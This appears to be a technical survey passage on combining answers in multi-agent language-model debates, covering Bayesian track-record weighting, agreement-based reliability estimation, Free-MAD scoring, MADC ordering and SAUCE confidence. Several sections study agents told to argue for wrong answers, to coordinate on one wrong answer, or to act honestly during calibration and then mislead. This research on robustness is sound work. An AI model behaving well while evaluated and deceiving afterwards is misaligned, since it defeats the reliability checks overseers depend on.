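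An agent's weight is zero when it does as well as random guessing and negative when it does worse. On a yes-or-no question, an agent that is right 20% of the time is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time, provided the system reverses the first agent's answers. A system with negative weights can therefore use agents that do worse than chance, though Ai and colleagues suggest excluding them.

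### Counting debate moves as evidence

In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) apply these ideas to a whole debate. Their method, Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation (BDA), uses the record of who supported which answer, but not the text of the arguments or the agents' stated confidence.

In their debates, three agents first propose answers. In each of two further rounds, each agent chooses one of three moves, and the system counts it as follows:

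- a proposal endorses the agent's own answer
- a concession endorses the answer of the agent it agrees with
- a challenge rejects the answer it attacks.

The survival rate penalises an agent for changing its mind, but this measure does not. An agent that moves from a wrong answer to the right one has endorsed both, and the later endorsement counts in favour of the right answer.

The method then asks how well each agent's moves fit each possible answer. Suppose x of an agent's moves are consistent with an answer and y are not. For two options, the agent's evidence factor for that answer is

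F = B(α + x, β + y),

where α and β describe the agent's expected reliability as a Beta distribution. B is the Beta function: B(u, v) is the area under the curve θ^(u − 1) × (1 − θ)^(v − 1) between 0 and 1. The formula averages over all the reliabilities the agent might have. Multiplying the three agents' factors by the answer's prior probability, and rescaling so that the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1, gives the posterior.

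For an agent with α = 3 and β = 1, whose expected reliability is 75%, one endorsement multiplies the odds of an answer by 3, as it does under the Nitzan–Paroush rule. Two endorsements multiply the odds by 6 instead of 9, and three by 10 instead of 27. Repeated moves count for less because the agent's reliability is uncertain and all its moves depend on the same unknown value.

#### Setting each agent's prior

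The priors come from about 25 labelled questions. On these, the system measures each agent's reliability as the share of its moves that are consistent with the right answer. It then sets

prior mean = base + κ × (agent's reliability − panel's average reliability),

with limits at 0.05 and 0.95. The base is slightly above one half, and κ controls how much the agents' priors differ. A strength s turns the mean into the two parameters: α is the mean times s, and β is the remainder of s. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the settings on part of the labelled data and tests them on the rest, chooses the base, κ and s.

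One of Stan and Napoletano's examples shows the effect of a bad track record. The right answer is True. They had instructed Agents 1 and 2 to argue against it, and both argued for False throughout. Agent 3, which was honest, proposed True, switched to False after a challenge, and then switched back.

| Agent | Past reliability | Prior mean | Moves for True | Moves for False | Multiplies odds of True by |
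|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

The combined odds for True are about 8.3 to 1, a probability of 89%. Most of this evidence comes from the two agents that argued for False, because their prior means are below one half. A majority vote chose False. A survival rate would also have favoured Agents 1 and 2, which never changed their answers.

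#### Tempering for correlated moves

With more than two options, the system also divides the evidence factor by K − 1 for every move that does not endorse the answer, because an agent is unlikely to pick one particular wrong option by chance. But this also makes repeated moves look like very strong evidence. On a question with four options, three endorsements by the 75% agent multiply the odds of its answer against any one rival by 270.

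The moves are not independent, since an agent that proposes an answer in one round tends to defend it in the next. Stan and Napoletano correct for this by raising the evidence to a power τ between 0 and 1. When τ is 0.25, the factor of 270 falls to about 4. If all the answers start with equal probabilities, the correction changes the system's confidence but not which answer wins.

Stan and Napoletano measured calibration error, the average gap between a method's confidence and its accuracy. The tempering correction reduced it from 0.30 to 0.05 on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, and from 0.18 to 0.04 on four-option MMLU questions.

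### Small gains with honest agents

The main panel consisted of Gemma-3-27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1-nano. On 4,500 trials with true-or-false claims, BDA was slightly more accurate than a majority vote and much better calibrated.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.734 | 0.160 |
| Best single agent | 0.744 | 0.067 |
| BDA with individual priors | 0.751 | 0.016 |

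BDA's lead over majority vote is 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 2.4. Its lead over the best single agent is small enough to be due to chance. A modest gain is to be expected, because the agents had similar reliabilities of 0.74, 0.68 and 0.68. Their Nitzan–Paroush weights would be 1.05, 0.75 and 0.75, so the two weaker agents together would always outvote the strongest, as in a majority vote. To do better than majority vote, BDA has to use the later moves or a κ that exaggerates the differences between agents.

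The later moves contributed little. Compared with the opening answers alone, the full debate corrected 185 decisions but made 168 others wrong. On questions with more options, BDA was slightly less accurate than majority voting, scoring 0.614 against 0.619 on PubMedQA and 0.764 against 0.770 on MMLU.

The calibration advantage is also easy to reproduce without BDA if labelled questions are available. A unanimous vote counts as 100% confidence, although 18% of unanimous panels were wrong. When Stan and Napoletano used the labelled questions to correct the majority vote's confidence, its calibration error fell to 0.006.

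### Larger gains with persistently wrong agents

Track records helped much more when some agents were consistently wrong. Stan and Napoletano instructed one or two of the three agents to argue against the right answer in both the labelled questions and the test. They compared several versions of BDA, including one that gave all agents the same prior and one that learned a full confusion matrix for each agent.

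| Method | Claims, one wrong agent | Claims, two wrong agents | PubMedQA, one | PubMedQA, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.3% | 36.9% | 44.2% | 20.9% |
| BDA, one shared prior | 55.5% | 20.5% | 44.1% | 3.8% |
| BDA, individual priors | 79.4% | 73.4% | 60.8% | 47.1% |
| BDA, confusion matrices | 81.2% | 89.2% | 74.4% | 84.0% |

BDA did worse than a plain vote when it used a shared prior, so its benefit comes from the individual records rather than from Bayes' rule alone. A logistic regression on the counts of moves in those records did about as well as BDA with individual records on the claims with one wrong agent, and better on MMLU.

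The debate mostly lowered accuracy. When Stan and Napoletano reran BDA using only the answers agents gave before the debate, accuracy was higher in eleven of twelve comparisons. With two wrong agents on the claims, the version with individual priors reached 93.3% accuracy on the opening answers, compared with 73.6% on the full debate, because the wrong agents had persuaded honest ones. Even with one wrong agent, honest agents switched to its answer 11% of the time on the claims and 19% of the time on PubMedQA.

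An accuracy of 93.3% is far above what the same panel achieved with three honest agents, partly because of the experiment's design. The wrong agents' instructions included the right answer so that they could argue against it, and a system that learns to reverse their votes can recover that information. A model that is merely weak doesn't have this information, so its votes cannot reveal the right answer in this way.

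Tests with weak agents are therefore a better guide to ordinary use. When Stan and Napoletano replaced one agent with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model that performed near chance, majority vote scored 68.4%, BDA with individual priors scored 70.5%, and BDA with confusion matrices scored 72.4%.

### Why agreement alone cannot settle who is reliable

With the Dawid–Skene model, we can infer reliability from how often agents agree, without paying for labelled questions. The expectation–maximisation algorithm starts with a guess about the right answers, often the majority's, and uses it to estimate each agent's reliability. It then uses those reliabilities to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

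On yes-or-no questions, agreement rates alone cannot distinguish agents that are usually right from agents that are usually wrong. Two independent agents agree on 68% of questions whether each is right 80% of the time or 20% of the time. In general, reversing every answer and replacing each reliability p with 1 − p leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged, so adding more unlabelled questions does not help determine which version is true. That requires something else, such as labels or an assumption that most agents are usually right.

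That assumption fails when the majority is unreliable. When two of the three agents were wrong, the unlabelled method got 17.5% of the true-or-false claims right. Reversing all its answers would have raised this to 82.5%, but nothing in the unlabelled data indicated that the answers should be reversed.

More options can break the symmetry. If errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, right answers coincide more often than wrong ones. For two agents with the same reliability p, the chance of agreement is

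p² + (1 − p)²/(K − 1).

With four options, this is 65% when p is 0.8 and 25% when p is 0.2. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that with three or more options, agreement patterns are enough to determine the reliabilities in this model. The proof requires at least three agents that perform above or below chance.

Their experiment shows the idea can work in practice. They combined nine models with up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions and learned the weights without labels. The panel scored 76.9%, 2.0 points above its best member. Weights learned from labels were not significantly better.

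The method can still fail when models share errors. When two wrong agents on MMLU coordinated on the same answer, the unlabelled method tested by Stan and Napoletano chose that answer almost every time, and its accuracy was 0.1%. Ordinary models also share mistakes, though less systematically. The method can also do poorly with a small panel. With three honest agents on the true-or-false claims, it just copied one of them, and its accuracy of 65.9% was well below the majority vote's 73.4%.

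Confusion matrices are hard to use in practice for open-ended questions because they need a fixed list of possible answers, as *Best-of-∞* (2025) points out. Rozza and colleagues avoid the full matrix and treat the answers the models gave as the options, but their method cannot choose a right answer that no model gave.

### When a track record misleads

A track record predicts an agent's reliability only if the agent keeps behaving as it did on the labelled questions. Stan and Napoletano tested agents that behaved honestly during calibration and then opposed the right answer. With two such agents, BDA's accuracy on the claims fell to 17%, compared with 37% for a majority vote, because BDA had rated those agents as reliable during calibration.

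Adding newly labeled questions to the calibration set limits the loss of accuracy. Accuracy recovered to 45% when 20% of the calibration questions came from after the change, and to 56% when 30% did. A designer can also get early warning of a change by comparing an agent's old and new confusion matrices. With 20% new questions, the matrices already differed by more than twice what chance variation would produce.

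Confusion matrices are more fragile than single reliabilities because they also record which wrong answers an agent tends to give. On PubMedQA with two wrong agents, the matrix version scored 84% when that pattern stayed the same. When the pattern changed, its accuracy across PubMedQA and MMLU was between 53% and 58%, no better than that of the version using single reliabilities.

The question topics can change too. Stan and Napoletano learned reliabilities on two sets of claims and tested them on a third. BDA was better calibrated than majority voting on all three sets but more accurate on only two. Its accuracy advantage disappeared when they applied the learned reliabilities to PubMedQA.

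Finally, the system must be able to identify the same agent each time. In a simulation where two randomly chosen agents gave some wrong answers on each question, no version of BDA beat majority voting when those agents were wrong in a moderate share of their moves. Copies of one model pose a similar problem, because a label such as Agent 1 doesn't help predict which copy will make a mistake on the next question.

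## Rules that count a change of answer as progress

The survival rate counts every change of answer against the agent that made it, even when the new answer is better. Free-MAD, a debate method introduced in *FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025), does nearly the opposite. If agents change their answers only when they find an error, a change suggests that the old answer was wrong and the new one is better. Free-MAD keeps a running score for every answer that comes up in the debate and returns the one with the highest score, so the agents don't have to agree.

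### How Free-MAD scores a debate

Four events change an answer's score.

| Event | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| An agent gives an opening answer | That answer gains 20 |
| An agent keeps its answer | That answer gains 20 |
| An agent abandons an answer | The old answer loses 25 |
| An agent adopts a new answer | The new answer gains 30 |

Free-MAD multiplies the points by 1/(k + 1), where k is 0 for the opening answers, 1 for the first round of debate and so on. The first round therefore counts half as much as the opening answers, and the second a third as much. Cui and colleagues give later rounds less weight because agents have by then read more of one another's work and are therefore more likely to conform. If answers tie for the top score, the system picks one at random.

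Suppose agent X opens with answer A, and agents Y and Z open with B. After one round, Y has switched to A, while X and Z have kept their answers.

| Agent | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| X keeps A | 20 + 10 = 30 | 0 |
| Y moves from B to A | 15 | 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 |
| Z keeps B | 0 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| Total | 45 | 37.5 |

Free-MAD returns A. The survival rate doesn't separate the two answers, because X and Z both score 1 and Y scores −1. Counting each pairwise challenge separately doesn't break the tie, because X and Z both still have a rate of 1, even though X has survived two challenges and Z only one.

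Free-MAD scores answers, whereas the survival rate scores agents. If agent Y switches to answer A, Y's survival rate falls but agent X's doesn't rise, even if X's argument persuaded Y. In Free-MAD, the same switch raises A's score. Free-MAD can also return an answer that no agent started with, which SVR-MAD can do only through its final vote. However, Free-MAD gives points for keeping an answer even if nobody disagreed with it, so some of its points don't come from surviving a challenge.

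### Keeping an answer still counts for more

Adopting an answer earns more points than keeping one, but the opening points change the balance. After one round, an agent that kept its answer has given it 30 points. An agent that switched has given 15 to its new answer and left 7.5 with its old one, a net advantage of only 7.5 for the new answer. When two answers compete, A's lead over B is therefore

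One rule scores answer A against answer B as 30 × (agents that kept A − agents that kept B) + 7.5 × (moves from B to A − moves from A to B), so an agent that keeps an answer counts four times as much as one that switches to it.

In a one-round debate among three or four agents, the answer that more agents kept always wins. Changes of mind matter only when equal numbers of agents kept each answer, as in the example above.

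With five agents, Free-MAD can even overrule a majority that formed during the debate. Suppose one agent opens with A and four with B, and two of the four then switch to A. A vote after the debate would choose A by three to two, but Free-MAD chooses B, which scores 75 points to A's 60. If all the agents open with the same wrong answer, the right answer leads after the first round of debate only if more than 80% of them switch to it. Although Free-MAD is meant to count a change of answer as progress, with these weights it is fairly close to a rule that favors agents that keep their answers.

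### When a switch favours the new answer

In the example with X, Y and Z, everything depends on how to interpret Y's switch, because X and Z kept opposite answers and their evidence cancels out. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the agents are independent, and each has a probability p of opening with the right answer. With the keep-rates a and b from before, the odds of A against B are

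((1 − p)(1 − b))/(p(1 − a)).

The numerator is the chance that an agent starts out wrong and corrects itself, and the denominator is the chance that it starts out right and gives up its answer. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, A has a 63% chance of being right if p is 60%, but only a 38% chance if p is 80%. The chance is 50% when p is 71%. Above that, Y was probably right the first time, even though agents give up wrong answers more often than right ones. Free-MAD uses fixed weights, so it chooses A in every case.

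Models differ a lot in how often their changes of answer are corrections. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 13 of GPT-5.2's 15 changes were corrections, compared with only five of Claude Sonnet 4's 22. A rule that rewards new answers would have worked well for GPT-5.2, but most of the changes it rewarded in Claude Sonnet 4 would not have been corrections.

With more than two options, a switch can also go from one wrong answer to another. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, more than a third of the switches that followed peers' reasoning were of this kind. In the urn model of Choi and colleagues, an agent's belief in the right answer stays the same on average, so that model also gives no general reason to expect progress.

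Switching can also lead agents to agree on a wrong answer. Batra and colleagues found that debate made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when the same agents reconsidered alone. Free-MAD would give a wrong answer more points each time another agent switched to it. Its lower weights for later rounds reduce this effect but don't remove it.

### Telling agents to change only when they find an error

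Cui and colleagues use a strict prompt to try to make changes of answer more meaningful. They warn agents that some of the others may be spreading wrong answers on purpose. Each agent must explain its own reasoning, identify specific errors in its peers' reasoning, and check whether it has made similar mistakes. It must not use majority support as a reason to adopt an answer, and it should keep its own answer if it can't tell whether the others are right.

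If the prompt works as intended, agents will change their answers less often, and a larger share of the changes will be corrections. Suppose the share of answers that agents abandon falls from 20% to 4% for right answers and from 50% to 30% for wrong ones. Y's switch would favour A whenever p was below 88%, up from 71%. Keeping an answer would be weaker evidence that it is right, because a/b would fall from 1.6 to about 1.4. The best way to score a debate therefore depends on the prompt, and a designer who changes the prompt has to measure both keep-rates again.

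These numbers are invented, and a prompt may not work this well. The independent-thinking prompt that Hao and colleagues tested prevented slightly more useful switches than harmful ones.

An agent's explanation is also weak evidence that it changed its answer because it found an error. In the forced-answer test by Batra and colleagues, about half of the Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B agents that changed answers in a debate had already settled on the new answer before they wrote any reasoning.

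One transcript that Cui and colleagues published shows how unreliable these explanations can be. The task was to decode a message, which a peer had correctly read as "ENCRYPTED WORD". Under the strict prompt, an agent called this a mistake and decoded both words as "ENCRYPTED", but still chose the right option.

### Free-MAD's test results

Cui and colleagues tested the scoring rule and the strict prompt separately, on questions about mathematics, logic and cryptography. For AIME, a mathematics competition, they used groups of three agents that combined Qwen1.5-7B-Chat with DeepSeek-V3. For everything else, they used groups of four that combined Qwen1.5-7B-Chat with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The table shows average accuracy after one round of debate.

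| Prompt | Free-MAD scoring | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | 64.4% | 55.7% |
| Ordinary debate prompt | 61.4% | 54.1% |

The scoring rule accounts for most of the gain. It added about 9 percentage points with the strict prompt and 7 with the ordinary one, while the strict prompt itself added 2 or 3. After two rounds, on the six question sets other than AIME, Free-MAD scored 70.4% with the strict prompt and 69.2% with the ordinary one. Majority voting scored 62.5% and 62.7% respectively, so the strict prompt did not improve majority voting.

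Each of those six sets had 80 questions. The gap between the full method and ordinary debate with a vote was 37 questions out of 480, which is hard to explain by chance. But the gap on a single set could be very small, and on logical fallacies it was one question.

The gain could have other causes, so it doesn't show that changes of answer are a good sign. A vote among four agents often ends in a tie, and Free-MAD can use the opening answers to break many of these ties. A simple vote that broke ties the same way might achieve part of the gain, but the experiment didn't include one. The groups also combined a small, older model with a much stronger one. If the stronger model kept its answers more often, a rule that gives 30 points for a kept answer would have favoured that model.

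Cui and colleagues also tested Free-MAD with half of the agents blocked from receiving messages. Accuracy under majority voting fell by as much as 20%, while Free-MAD's stayed about the same. Agents that receive no messages mostly keep their answers, and Free-MAD gives those answers points as usual.

Nobody has yet compared Free-MAD directly with SVR-MAD. Jiang and colleagues did not test their method against Free-MAD, and Cui and colleagues compared Free-MAD only with versions of the original debate method by Du and colleagues. The two sets of results come from different models and questions, so the size of each method's gain is weak evidence about which is better. A fair test would give both methods the same opening answers and the same number of tokens.

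### Path consistency and the order of answers

A measure called path consistency sounds as if it rewards agents whose answers stay the same over time, but it actually measures agreement between agents. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, define an agent's path as its sequence of answers. Its path consistency in a given round is

the sum, over all the other agents, of the probability that they give the same answer in that round.

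If each agent has given one definite answer, an agent's score is the number of other agents that agree with it. In the example, Y and Z each score 1 at the start and X scores 0. After the debate, X and Y score 1 and Z scores 0. Z kept its answer, but Y, the only agent that had agreed with it, changed its own. Some of the weighted votes that Motger and colleagues reviewed do reward stability over time.

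MADC uses path consistency to decide the order in which agents read one another's responses, not to choose the final answer. It puts the agent with the highest score last because models tend to favour whatever they read last. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues first used the answer key to show that debates became more accurate when the right answers came last. MADC instead uses the most widely shared answer as a guess at the right one.

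The table shows accuracy on logical deduction problems with ten agents and one round of debate.

| Model | Vote without debate | Ordinary debate | Debate with MADC | Debate with right answers last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.4% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 90.4% |

MADC improved debate for all three models, but with the first two a vote without any debate was still better.

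Order effects are a problem for any rule that counts a change of answer as progress. In a test on a few selected questions, later agents had more influence whether they were right or wrong. An agent may therefore switch because of where an answer appeared in its prompt, and Free-MAD would still give the new answer extra points. Combining Free-MAD with MADC could make this worse, because MADC puts the most popular answer in the most persuasive position. Shuffling the order separately for each agent would at least stop one answer from always having the advantage.

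### SAUCE's running confidence

SAUCE, a method by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, also uses the debate's history, but to judge how far to trust the result rather than to choose between answers. A system could use SAUCE to decide which questions to pass to a person or a stronger model.

SAUCE takes two measurements in each round. M is the share of agents that gave the most common answer. R is the average uncertainty of the agents' token probabilities, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The method also carries forward a confidence estimate m and a variance v, which describes how uncertain that estimate is. Before each round, it computes

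m′ = λm and v′ = λ²v + q.

The factor λ slightly shrinks the old estimate, and q adds some uncertainty because the debate may have changed the agents' views. SAUCE then calculates the gain g and updates both quantities:

g = v′/(v′ + R)

new m = m′ + g(M − m′)

new v = (1 − g)v′.

These are the equations of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. The gain g determines how far the estimate moves towards the latest level of agreement. If the agents wrote with little uncertainty, R is small, so g is close to 1 and the estimate moves most of the way. If R is large, the estimate stays closer to its previous value. The final confidence is the average of m over all rounds.

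The settings for debates are λ = 0.95 and q = 0.1, with starting values of m = 0 and v = 0.25. If all the agents agree in the opening round, the estimate rises to 0.77 when R is 0.1, but only to 0.39 when R is 0.5. Because the estimate starts at zero, uncertain writing lowers the group's confidence even when everyone agrees.

SAUCE does not track which answer has the majority. In the example with X, Y and Z, the majority moves from B to A, but M is two-thirds both before and after. M would also be two-thirds both times if Y had kept B. If the token uncertainty were the same too, SAUCE would give the two debates the same confidence.

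A simpler method is to count how many times the majority answer changes and treat more changes as a warning. The table compares this with SAUCE and with the average of M over all rounds. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model and questions | SAUCE | Count of majority changes | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
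| Qwen3-4B, BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OlympiadBench | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, BBEH-mini (harder reasoning tasks) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

SAUCE beat the count of changes in five of the six tests, and in the sixth it did no better than chance. Its largest lead came on MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-4B, the combination used to tune its settings. Average agreement, which needs no token probabilities, came much closer to SAUCE than the count of changes did.

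Part of SAUCE's advantage probably comes from debates in which the agents agreed from the start and never changed their answers, which made up two-thirds of the Qwen3-4B debates on MMLU-Pro. The other two methods give all these debates the same score, but SAUCE can still rank them by token uncertainty.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to updating the estimate round by round, because SAUCE scored 0.77 while an average of M that gave less weight to uncertain rounds scored only 0.68 on the same debates. But that average is exactly 1 whenever the agents always agree, however uncertain they are. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of updating round by round from the effect of token uncertainty.

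A better test fed SAUCE the same measurements from each debate in reverse order. On MMLU-Pro, this lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.72 with Qwen3-4B and from 0.70 to 0.65 with GPT-5.4-mini. On the other four sets it changed the AUROC by less than 0.02, and on BBH the reversed order was slightly better.
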